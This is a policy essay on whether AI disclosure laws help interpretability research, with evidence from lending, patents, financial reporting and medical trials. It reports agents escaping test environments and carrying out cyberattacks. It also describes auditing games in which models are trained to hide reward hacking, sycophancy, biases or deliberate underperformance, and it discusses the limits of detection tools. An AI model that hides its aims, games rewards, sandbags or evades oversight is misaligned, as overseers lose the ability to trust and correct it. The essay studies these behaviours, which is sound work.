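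An account from inside Anthropic offers some indirect evidence. Under the company's old safety policy, finding that a model had crossed certain danger thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause or slow development. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed them, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions. GovAI also notes that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold.

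This policy was voluntary, and the pressure came more from having to act on a finding than from having to publish it. The pressure affected how staff interpreted tests, but Karnofsky does not describe anyone cancelling a test. Anthropic responded by removing the automatic pause, which he expects to make honest risk reports easier to write. The change also allows the company to publish an alarming finding and carry on as before.

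People may avoid awkward facts even if their company has no policy of doing so. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) summarises experiments in which people decided how to divide money with someone else. When the effect on the other person was uncertain, some participants used the uncertainty as an excuse to be selfish while still appearing fair. A manager who wants to release a model might similarly prefer that nobody start a new probe just before the release. The experiments did not involve AI companies, so the claim about managers is only a prediction.

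One remedy is to limit who sees the results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that developers may be more willing to let outside evaluators work within the company if the public learns little or nothing about the review. Its options range from complete secrecy, through only a statement that a review took place, to detailed public reports. In some versions, the developer can correct factual errors and ask for redactions, but the evaluators control the text. The more secretive options would preserve developers' incentive to look for problems, but other researchers would learn nothing from the findings.

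### Lawyers and the written record

Even a finding that a company leaves out of its public reports can end up in court. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* notes that both companies had themselves reported that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and carried out cyberattacks.

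Eight states have also sued OpenAI. Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* quotes the Kansas attorney general, who wrote that the company had "recently admitted to a torrent of instances" of dangerous behaviour by its models, including hacking into other companies. He is using OpenAI's own disclosures against it. Iowa and Nebraska also cite its agents' misconduct, according to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*. Arkansas has asked a court to halt the testing of advanced models until OpenAI has adequate safeguards. If a judge applied that request literally, the order could stop some of the tests that show whether the safeguards work.

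A cautious lawyer might react by controlling what researchers write down. Suppose one of Birch's researchers drafts this sentence:

> The deception feature was active in 9% of the transcripts, often just before the model reported that it had finished a task.

After a legal review, the report reads:

> Feature 20,418 showed elevated activity in a subset of transcripts. The significance of this is unclear.

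The second version is accurate, and may even be fairer, since researchers often mislabel features. But another team reading it would not know there was anything to follow up. Interpretability findings are especially likely to be edited this way because they are uncertain and sound like accusations. A written description of a model's activations might include the claim that the model plans to hide a file. Even if that claim were false, as details in such descriptions sometimes are, the company would still have to explain it to a jury.

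Lawyers could also ask staff to discuss such results only in meetings. This would leave fewer written records for the company to disclose and for new researchers to learn from.

Concealment carries legal risks too. The states accuse OpenAI of misleading customers about safety, and Engadget reports that they want it to disclose its products' risks clearly. A company that found a danger and described it only vaguely would give the states a stronger case. Since careful records can also serve as a defence, the best legal advice may be to investigate thoroughly, fix what can be fixed and document both.

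The subpoenas and lawsuits are real, and they give lawyers a motive to limit what researchers write. It is a prediction, however, that lawyers at AI companies will do so enough to harm interpretability research.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) says that developers may also be reluctant to share the results of stress tests, which try to defeat their safeguards, if the results make the safeguards look weak. It recommends giving trusted third parties the more sensitive information about how companies use their own models. It adds that experts who receive details of the safeguards can help developers find weaknesses.

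### Researchers who become report writers

Writing the required reports could take time away from research, because the people who understand the tests best are usually the ones who would otherwise be doing research. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that safety-minded staff often do much of the work that a company's safety policy creates, and that this work may draw them away from what should be their top priorities.

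The loss depends on how often a company releases models and how much it has to write about each one. Suppose Birch has 20 interpretability researchers and releases six models a year. If each release takes three of them away from research for three weeks, Birch loses 54 person-weeks, or about 6% of the team's working year. If each release took half the team away for a month, Birch would lose more than a quarter.

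Anthropic's experience with security suggests that a public target can also distort the work. Its old policy committed it to a security standard, and much of the effort went into a few prominent measures, above all limits on how much data can leave its systems at once, which make it harder to steal a model's weights. Karnofsky thinks these measures were a reasonable bet, but worries that the company may have underinvested in many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. He is also unsure whether its work on blocking requests about chemical and biological weapons deserved all the attention it got.

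A promise about interpretability could have the same effect. If Birch commits in its framework to running a probe on every release, the team has to keep the probe working, whatever else it discovers. A researcher with an idea for a better way to find features may have to wait to pursue it until the probe works on the new model.

Writing a disclosure can also be useful research. Karnofsky worked on Anthropic's 2025 report on its safeguards and found that collecting information from many parts of the company gave staff a much better view of the biggest weaknesses. An interpretability team that had to explain why it trusted a probe might discover that nobody had measured the probe's error rate.

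The extra burden may also be small. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the law would formalise practices many frontier developers already followed. But that suggests the law requires little new research from these companies.

The evidence that public commitments affect priorities therefore covers one developer and comes from someone who helped run its policy and had argued for changing it. His evidence concerns security and misuse under a voluntary policy, so it is still a prediction that a disclosure law will take researchers away from interpretability.

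### Tests that are easy to score

A company that chooses its own tests may choose tests with simple results. *Test Design*, an economic study of sellers who select both the test and what to reveal, concludes that pass-or-fail certificates are likely to dominate such a market. It also finds that a planner acting for society could give buyers better information by raising the standard needed to pass.

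Interpretability is a poor fit for that kind of certificate. Alder's hacking test gives a score to compare with its danger line, whereas hours of work on an attribution graph may explain nothing. Alder could spend the same money on another set of tasks and get a second score for its system card. Even within interpretability, a probe's accuracy score is easier to report than a partial account of how a model plans. A disclosure law could therefore encourage more probes while taking money from the basic research that might eventually produce better methods.

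There is a good case for simple scores, though. If xAI had promised only to consider its models' honesty carefully, instead of setting a numerical limit, nobody could have shown that it broke its word. A regulator could reasonably want scored tests to decide whether a model is acceptable, and more open-ended research to find out what those tests miss.

Developers relied mainly on behavioural evaluations before any of these laws existed, so the fact that they still do is not evidence that disclosure caused the preference. The laws could strengthen it, but it would take several years of reports to tell whether they had.

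### Reports that only satisfy the form

A company can also meet a vague duty by appearing to do the right things, which is known as symbolic compliance. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to unclear anti-discrimination laws by setting up policies and offices that signalled compliance, whether or not these changed how managers treated people. The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits may not expose the problem, because auditors often check an organisation's systems of control rather than the quality of its work.

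Alder could set up an Interpretability Review Board, describe it in its framework and have it meet before each release. At every meeting, the board could record that it had considered using interpretability methods and decided they were not appropriate. An Illinois auditor would find complete minutes showing that Alder had followed its framework, even though no one had examined any of its models' activations.

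Redactions could make an empty process harder to detect. Alder, for instance, might claim that its review board's methods are a trade secret. A Lawfare article on four state transparency bills argues that the bills' treatment of trade secrets could make them backfire, although it accepts that developers need to redact some sensitive information.

Karnofsky describes another way this can start. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that when the people who have to carry out a safety measure think it is unreasonable, they may work hard to satisfy its wording and lose sight of its purpose. If he is right, even a company that isn't cynical could produce empty reports. A conscientious researcher who has to run an outdated probe on every new model, for example, might do it as quickly as possible and go back to work that seems more useful.

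Outside reviews are the usual answer. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks, and proposes that independent reviewers check. Anthropic and G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, had already promised to commission such reviews. A reviewer checking compliance could discover that Birch had stopped running its probe, but would also have to judge the quality of the framework to discover that Alder's review board was pointless.

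AI developers already show some signs of symbolic compliance, since some of their safety frameworks are vague enough to follow without doing much. But a vague framework may also reflect real uncertainty about what to promise, and it does not prove that the company does no serious safety work.

Even weak reports can help researchers if there are enough of them to compare. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) suggests that when many companies' frameworks share a gap, the cause may be underdeveloped technical methods, which shows researchers where to direct their efforts. If Alder, Birch and all their competitors were vague about how they would detect a deceptive model, a funder might conclude that nobody yet had a reliable method and pay someone to look for one.

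## What happened when other fields were required to disclose or explain?

Whether a disclosure duty leads to more research depends on what a company has to reveal and what it loses by revealing it, so theory alone can't settle the question. Governments have imposed such duties on lenders, inventors, private companies and medical researchers. In three of these fields, researchers have measured what happened afterwards. In lending, the evidence comes mostly from timing.

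### Explaining automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. When a computer alone makes a significant decision about someone, such as refusing them credit, the regulation requires the organisation responsible to give that person "meaningful information about the logic involved". A recital, which is introductory text without binding force, adds that people should be able to obtain an explanation of the decision.

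Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argued that the GDPR created no binding right to an explanation, and that it might be impossible to explain to a layperson how a complex model works internally. They proposed counterfactual explanations instead, which tell a person what would have had to be different for the decision to change. In their example, a lender turns down an applicant who earns £30,000 and says that it would have offered the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000.

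To produce such an explanation, a program looks for the smallest change to a person's data that would change the model's output to the desired one. Wachter and colleagues tried this on a model that scored law students from their grade average, LSAT entrance exam result and race, where 0 was the average score. One student with a grade average of 3.1 and an LSAT result of 39 scored 0.17. The explanation was that an LSAT result of 34 would have given this student an average score.

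The smallest change depends on the measure used. Grade averages span a much narrower range than exam results. When the researchers ignored this difference, the program reached an average score for the same student by lowering the grade average to 1.5 and leaving the LSAT result almost unchanged at 38.4. Both explanations are true of the model, so a lender required to justify a refusal would have some freedom to choose its reason. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several explanations, which would reduce this freedom but not remove it.

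Counterfactuals can still show a student that a score depends on race, without any account of the model's internal computations. For the two black students in the example, the program's explanation included changing their race to white.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), a woman was refused a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check had rated her a poor risk. The EU's highest court disagreed with Wachter and colleagues about the law and held that she had "a genuine right to an explanation". It said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. But it said it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, the kind of explanation Wachter and colleagues had proposed.

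The same case shows that an explanation can satisfy officials without describing the real system. The credit agency told the woman that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the score it sent her indicated very good credit. An Austrian court saw clear signs that this information was untrue, because the actual assessment had classed her as unable to afford €10 a month. Another Austrian court had already ruled that the agency's explanation was inadequate. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing that ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, even though the agency had provided nothing new.

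Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has similarly required American lenders to give rejected applicants the specific, principal reasons for the decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, applied this to AI in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which said that lenders may not use a model so opaque that they can't give accurate reasons, and that failing to understand the model is no defence. SB 53 has no equivalent rule.

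A lender must name the factors that counted against the applicant, such as the age of their car, but need not explain how or why they did. The circular also warned that many explanation methods only approximate the model. Lenders must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may not be possible for the most opaque models.

The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, but the withdrawal did not repeal the act. The bureau finalised changes to its lending rules in April 2026. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three main changes, none of which concerns the notices lenders send to rejected applicants.

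### Did the demand for explanations produce research?

Research on explainable AI, which includes interpretability but also methods that never look inside a model, grew quickly in the years around the GDPR. Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, collected 5,199 papers through keyword searches, published reading lists and citations. He found general growth from year to year, with the largest spurts outside computer science in 2016, 2018 and 2021. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016 and began to apply it in 2018.

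Researchers knew about the GDPR. One of the mathematics papers that explainable-AI researchers in that field cited most often was about the regulation and its supposed "right to explanation". Before the GDPR took effect, Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reported that leading supporters of explainable AI had "hung their hopes" on it. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) mapped papers' keywords and found a shift towards "explainable AI" around 2018, which it linked to the regulation.

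But the US military was also paying for explainable AI research at the time. Its research agency, DARPA, planned a programme in 2015, according to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), and ran it from 2017 to 2021. The call for proposals, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), came out in August 2016, less than four months after the EU adopted the GDPR, but the planning came before the law's adoption, so the programme was probably not a response to it. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) mentions both DARPA and the GDPR in its history of the field.

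The growth in 2018 could therefore reflect European law, American funding, or the spread of neural networks that people found hard to understand. The growth in 2021 doesn't coincide with the start of either the law or the American programme. To separate these causes, a researcher would need to compare groups that the law affected differently, such as teams working on credit decisions in Europe and elsewhere. Jacovi did not make this comparison, and his keywords cover the whole field, so his count doesn't show how many of the papers examined a model's internals.

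Reports of how fast the field grew also need care. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) cites a review of the field for its claim that the number of papers at 12 leading conferences rose exponentially. But that review, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), says its sample as a whole did not grow exponentially, although the numbers at some conferences did. The sample included only five papers from 2014 and three from 2015, so almost any later interest would have looked like a surge.

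The American rule makes the legal explanation look even weaker. Lenders had to give reasons for decades before explainable AI became a popular subject. The rule presumably didn't lead to such research sooner because lenders' older scoring systems were simple enough to explain. A legal duty may create demand for research only once companies want to use models they can't explain. Even then, a lender can comply by keeping its simple model. Amodei's example of mortgage lenders who avoid opaque models suggests that some have done so.

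The clearest evidence that the GDPR prompted research is the paper by Wachter and colleagues, who designed their method, counterfactual explanations, with the regulation in mind. They considered interpretability important and wanted researchers to pursue it, but they saw it as an advantage that counterfactuals "bypass" the difficulty of explaining a model's internal workings. Their method made it easier to comply with the law without doing interpretability research.

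Something similar could happen with language models. Suppose a law required Birch, the hypothetical developer with the probe, to explain to users why its model refused a request. Birch could reword the request until the model complied, then tell the user that the model would have answered if the request had not mentioned a password. Birch could produce this explanation without looking at the model's activations. The explanation would help the user, but it would be much less helpful to an official who wanted to know whether the model was deceiving its testers.

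### Publishing patent applications earlier

Inventors also worried about disclosure in the 1990s, when Congress considered making them publish their patent applications sooner. At the time, the US patent office kept an application secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average in 2000. It never published failed applications. Twenty-six Nobel laureates wrote to the Senate that earlier publication would harm inventors and reduce the flow of new inventions.

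In 1999, Congress passed the American Inventors Protection Act, which requires the US patent office to publish applications 18 months after filing, starting with those filed on 29 November 2000. Inventors can keep an application secret until the patent is granted if they agree not to seek patents abroad. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) estimated that the law brought publication forward by about two years on average. The 2023 journal version lowered the estimate to about a year and a half.

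The internet bubble burst at about the same time as the law changed, so simply comparing patents before and after the law would be misleading. Hegde and colleagues therefore used 316,563 American applications from 1998 to 2003 for which the inventor had also sought a European patent on the same invention. The European office had always published applications after 18 months, so the law affected the American application but not the European one.

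Suppose, for example, that later patents cited American applications 10 times on average before the law and 12 times after it, while citations of European applications for the same inventions rose from 10 to 10.5. A general rise in interest in the inventions should affect both, so subtracting the European increase of 0.5 from the American increase of 2 leaves 1.5 extra citations that one can attribute to earlier publication.

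Citations of American patents over ten years rose by 14.7%, and the time a patent took to collect its first few citations fell by 25% to 29%. Inventors also seem to have wasted less effort repeating others' work. Overlap fell between very similar patents and rose between patents on more distant but related technologies, and applicants abandoned fewer applications.

Citations measure the spread of knowledge, not new research, so Hegde and colleagues also looked at companies' research spending. The law sped up publication most in fields where the patent office had been slowest. For every 16 months or so that publication came earlier in a company's fields, the company increased its spending on research and development by 4%. The researchers are more cautious about this finding than the one on citations, saying that publication "possibly" increases research spending.

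The design assumes that American inventors did not already learn everything they needed from the European publications. Hegde and colleagues support this assumption by showing that publishing in America had a larger effect when they used Japanese twins, which most American inventors could not read. The design has another limit that matters for the laureates' objection. Inventors who also applied in Europe could not opt out of publication, so the twins provide little evidence about small American inventors who wanted only an American patent and could still keep their applications secret.

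The effect was largest in fields where many applicants opted out, which suggests that publication spreads the most knowledge where people most want to keep it secret. AI companies guard their methods closely, so by this reasoning outsiders could learn a lot from their disclosures.

But a patent contains far more than the summaries SB 53 requires. By law, it must describe the invention clearly enough for a skilled person to make and use it. To describe its probe to the same standard, Birch would have to publish the training examples, the model layer it read from and the threshold for a positive reading.

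An inventor also gets a temporary monopoly in return for publishing. Under the 1999 law, an inventor who eventually receives the patent can claim royalties from anyone who used the invention between publication and the grant. Birch would have no such protection if it described its probe in a system card, unless it had also patented the probe. Inventors who prefer secrecy can also choose not to apply for a patent. The study therefore shows that detailed publication can encourage research when inventors have accepted it in exchange for legal protection, but not what would happen if they had to publish without that protection.

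### Financial reports and smaller firms

Private companies in Europe publish valuable information without getting a monopoly in return. EU rules require every company with limited liability to publish its accounts and a report on its risks, strategy, and research and development. Each country may let its smaller private firms publish only a shortened balance sheet. Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke (2019), in *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation*, examined whether these rules affect how much firms innovate.

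The researchers could not just compare firms that report with firms that don't, because the first group is larger. Instead, they used differences in countries' size limits. Suppose one country exempts firms with up to 50 employees and another exempts only those with up to 20. If many clothing manufacturers have 30 employees, they would have to report only in the second country. If nearly all software firms have 10, they would be exempt in both. If disclosure discourages innovation, clothing firms should then innovate less in the second country than in the first, while software firms should show no difference. The researchers applied each country's limits to a single European distribution of firm sizes for each industry, which prevented a country's unusually large or small firms from distorting the result.

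The study covered up to 26 countries from 2000 to 2018. It measured innovation mainly with an official survey in which firms say whether they have introduced a new or significantly improved product, process or method. The answers are confidential, so the reporting rules give firms no reason to change them.

When the rules required another 10% of an industry's firms to report, the share of firms that innovated was 5% lower (38% instead of 40%, for example). The average firm also spent less on innovation, but the industry as a whole did not. Both can be true if a few large firms raised their spending enough to offset cuts by many small ones. For example, if nine small firms each cut their spending from €1 million to €800,000 and one large firm raised its spending from €20 million to €21.8 million, the total would stay at €29 million.

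Breuer and colleagues think larger competitors use the accounts to find profitable small markets and then enter them. Other results fit this explanation. Firms subject to the rules had lower profit margins and earned less from products that were new to the market. They developed fewer innovations of their own but imitated others as much as before. Firms that did not have to report innovated more, apparently because they learned from those that did.

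Germany provided a second test because it had the same rules as other EU countries but did not enforce them until 2007. Enforcement affected limited-liability companies but not firms whose owners were personally liable for debts. Breuer and colleagues followed more than 20,000 firms from 2002 to 2013 and found that innovation fell in local markets with more limited-liability companies. Here even total spending fell. The decline came mainly from places where only one or two firms made a particular product, so hardly any other firms nearby could learn from the accounts.

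The researchers caution that spending less on innovation isn't always bad for society and that their measures did not always agree. They also can't tell whether small firms suffered because they were small or because the largest firms had to report under every country's rules and so experienced no change.

SB 53 doesn't require small developers to publish a framework, so a start-up that builds interpretability tools would be like Europe's exempt firms, which gained from what others disclosed. The German result is also less worrying for AI than it looks, because several companies are trying to build the most capable models and each can learn from the others' reports.

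The harm to the firms that had to report is more relevant. Accounts can show that a market is profitable without revealing how to make the product, and this seems to have been enough to attract competitors. A system card could have a similar effect if it revealed that Birch's interpretability team had found a way to make the model cheaper to run. Birch might then do less of that research, or leave it out of the framework. If the European pattern applies to AI, disclosure should discourage commercially valuable interpretability research more than research that matters only for safety, such as work on Birch's probe.

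### Naming the measure before the trial

Medicine had a different problem, which was that researchers could decide after a trial which measure counted as the main result. A trial of a heart drug might record deaths, heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure and cholesterol, and the researchers could then choose one that made the drug look good. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to affect any one measure, the chance that it will appear to affect at least one of 20 independent measures is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

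A 1997 US law set up ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register in which researchers must state their main measure, the primary outcome, in advance. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked for every large trial of a drug or dietary supplement for heart disease funded between 1970 and 2012 by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency. They found 55 that met their criteria. Of these, 30 were published before 2000 and had not been registered in advance, while the other 25 had been.

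The treatment improved the primary outcome in 17 of the 30 earlier trials (57%) but in only 2 of the 25 later ones (8%). In 12 of the later trials, researchers reported a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. Without the register, they might have presented that benefit as the main result. About a quarter of the earlier publications did not identify a primary outcome.

Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations. Comparing new drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos would make a benefit harder to show, but the share of trials that used placebos hardly changed (60% before and 64% after). Industry funding was common in the later trials and should have made a benefit more likely to appear. Two other explanations are harder to rule out. Ordinary heart care may have improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add, and closer involvement by the institute may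 have made the trials more rigorous. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the change, because their study was small and much else may have changed around 2000.

Later evidence suggests that a low success rate is normal for very large trials, though perhaps not as low as 8%. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* examined 120 such trials and found that the treatment significantly improved the primary outcome in 33, or about 28%.

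AI developers could just as easily choose which interpretability measures to report after seeing the results. Birch could run 20 probes for deception on a new model, get worrying readings from four and describe only the other 16 in its system card. If its framework had named the probes in advance, SB 53 would require it to summarise the results of all 20.

Two differences weaken the comparison. Medical researchers had to name a specific outcome, whereas an AI developer can rewrite its framework before it tests the next model, and the framework may be too vague to identify a particular probe. The heart trials also depended on public money, and Kaplan and Irvin studied what the published trials reported, not how many trials researchers chose to run, so their results can't show whether an AI company would respond to the same rule by running fewer tests, as some of the economic models predict.

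### Which features went with more research?

The best evidence that disclosure led to more research comes from the patent rule. It made inventors publish enough detail for others to build on, and it protected them from being copied. European financial reporting exposed commercially useful information without this protection, and fewer of the firms that had to report innovated. Exempt firms gained, so total innovation within industries did not fall. Legal protection may explain much of the contrast, but the two studies also looked at different kinds of firms and measured innovation differently.

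The demands for explanations coincided with a lot of research, some of it inspired by the law. But lawmakers and judges wanted explanations that an ordinary person could understand and use, which favoured simple statements about inputs and outputs. A rule requiring explanations for specialists might have encouraged more work on internals, but none of these cases involved one.

Trial registration was associated with fewer favourable results, probably in part because researchers had committed to a measure before they knew the answer. Committing to a measure in advance would also make interpretability results more informative, even if it led to no extra research.

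Like European financial reporting, California's law makes companies publish information without protecting them from imitation, although they may redact trade secrets. It can also work like trial registration when a company names a specific test in its framework. But it doesn't require the reproducible detail that made patents useful to other inventors.

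## Are interpretability results reliable enough to report as safety evidence?

Even a law that required as much detail as a patent does would reward interpretability research only if the results were informative about a model's safety. Current methods can support some narrow claims and show investigators where to look, but they can't establish that a model has no hidden aims. Much of the evidence on these methods comes from auditing games, in which researchers train a flaw into a model and see whether others can find it.

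### Searching for a planted objective

Amodei's essay mentions one such game, which Marks and colleagues described in March 2025 in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue and conceal a secret objective, reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in how a model is graded. Anthropic later explained that this objective led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

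That alone doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. In Anthropic's earlier experiments with this game, interpretability tools worked by helping the auditor trace the strange behaviour to the training data that caused it. In a real case, such data might be extremely rare, or no particular data might be responsible.

In 2026 Anthropic therefore tested whether an AI agent could win the game without seeing the training data. Without natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into text, the agent found the motivation in less than 3% of attempts, even when it had other interpretability tools. With NLAs it succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, so it still failed most of the time.

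### A comparison across 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger test. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour either with example conversations or with invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder method or a stronger one that also penalised confessions. This gave them four models for each behaviour, or 56 in total.

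Their auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most experiments it also had one extra tool. Each attempt ended with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each tool. The table shows its success rate with chat alone, with each of the three best tools, and with the worst tool.

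| What the auditor could do | Needs white-box access? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | No | 35.5% |
| Have the target continue plain text, outside the chat format | No | 58.0% |
| Have the target write the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Write the first words of the target's reply | No | 51.6% |
| Alter the target's activations to make it more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

Each of the three best tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts to get the target to reveal something. The honesty tool did worse than chat alone because it often made models report faults they didn't have, so the agent wasted time on false leads.

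Other white-box tools did better, but only on some models. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the equivalent models trained on conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models with the stronger training, which were best at keeping their secret, it fell by 3 to 4 percentage points.

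The agent's limitations were partly responsible. One target cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding. A more capable auditor might have followed up on those features. In another case, a sparse autoencoder helped the agent recognise a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 using chat alone. Two of the black-box tools helped it recognise the same bias in 15.

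Black-box tools don't always suffice, though. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a 2025 auditing game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

### Do planted flaws make a fair test?

A planted flaw may be easier to see in a model's activations than a natural one. If researchers train a model to keep the word "moon" secret, "moon" may show up in its activations during a conversation about something else. The cause of a natural mistake is usually somewhere in the conversation, so it doesn't stand out in the activations.

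*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied mistakes that nobody had planted. For example, Google's open model Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code, giving its output range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The names of two parameters, "max" and "min", apparently caused the error. The model gave a wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts with those names, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers changed them to "a" and "b".

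The researchers then showed another AI model the original conversation and a proposed edit of this kind, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some of these predictors could also use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model that answers questions about activations. None of the tools improved the predictions. This was true of predictors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, even after Claude Fable 5 spent a night looking for better ways to use the tools. The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The NLA's output stated the cause outright for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

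This result is less damaging to interpretability than it sounds. Researchers don't need such a tool to learn how an edit affects a model, because they can make the edit and observe the effect. Karvonen and colleagues also barred the predictors from altering activations, so the study did not test interventions like the one that changed "Austin" to "Sacramento". But the researchers argue that failure on questions with checkable answers is a bad sign for harder questions, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test.

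Planted flaws can also make a tool look worse than it is. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compares two models that showed the same planted quirk about 71% of the time. Training had damaged one so badly that it repeated itself in ordinary conversation. The logit lens, a simple method that shows which words a model would predict from an intermediate layer, found signs of the quirk more often in the undamaged model. Across 19 models with planted quirks, the lens's success correlated at 0.76 with scores on a general knowledge test. A developer that reports how often its method finds planted flaws should therefore also describe how it planted them.

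### Convincing labels and descriptions can be wrong

To name a feature, a person or an AI model looks at the texts that activate it most and writes down what they have in common. The usual check is whether the label predicts when the feature activates on other text. Šekrst and Geld (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a label can pass this check even if it describes something that merely tends to accompany what actually activates the feature. Suppose Birch, the hypothetical developer with the probe, labels a feature "deception" because it responds to stories about swindlers, but the feature actually represents crime fiction. The feature will raise an alarm when a novelist asks for help with a crime plot, and miss a model that fakes its test results.

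NLAs don't use feature labels but have a similar weakness. Training rewards a description if it allows the second model to rebuild the activations, whether or not the description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a text about a historical dynasty. An NLA may wrongly report that the text mentions a particular king, but the king's name could still help the second model rebuild the activations because it indicates the right dynasty.

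In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a scoring model compared the true account of an activation with eight alternatives in each of 40 conversations. It picked the true account in all 320 comparisons with accounts of other activations, but in only 56% to 64% of comparisons with fluent accounts that contained one to four false claims, when guessing would achieve 50%. A natural language autoencoder may therefore be a good guide to what a model is processing but a poor one to the details, such as whether the model plans to delete a file or has only read an instruction not to.

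Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims by adding a short final stage of training in which an AI judge rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judge could check claims about the text, but not claims about what the model intended. They also found that long training made NLAs worse at some tasks even as reconstruction continued to improve. A developer could therefore truthfully report a rising reconstruction score for a tool that was becoming less useful to auditors.

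Claims that a model recognised a test are hard to check because nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked them indirectly by rewriting test prompts to make them more realistic. The NLA's output then indicated recognition less often, as expected if it were detecting real suspicion. Šekrst and Geld reply that it might be detecting only artificial wording, which would also become rarer in the rewritten prompts. Either way, the result gives developers a reason to make their tests more realistic.

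### A correct explanation may cover very little

Circuit tracing gave Anthropic's researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also relies on a simplified stand-in for the model, and Šekrst and Geld point out that a stand-in can match the original's outputs while computing them differently. Intervening in the real model, as the researchers did with the Dallas question, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the features they manipulate still come from the stand-in.

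NLAs work on many more prompts, but each one Anthropic tested reads a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. Their descriptions preserve enough information to recover 60% to 80% of the variation in that layer's activations. Other layers may contain different information. When Bazzani and Mossing tested models that were hiding a secret word, an NLA found some of the words more reliably in an early layer than in the later one it had trained on. A developer that says it "examined the model's activations" may therefore have missed relevant information in layers it didn't examine.

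Anthropic also considers it impractical to run an NLA over every token (a word or part of a word) of a long transcript, because the NLA writes hundreds of tokens about each activation it reads. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations from neighbouring tokens. This helped reveal invented information, which leaves signs throughout the passage, but obscured the secret words, which were clearest at the start of the model's reply.

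### Finding nothing proves little

Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, identifies the difficulty of proving that deception is absent as one of the field's basic limitations. Anthropic's auditing game shows why. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Birch's model has a hidden motivation. Birch's auditor would find it 15% of the time, the best rate in Anthropic's test, and never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds nothing, the chance that the motivation exists falls only to

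(0.1 × 0.85) / (0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9) ≈ 8.6%.

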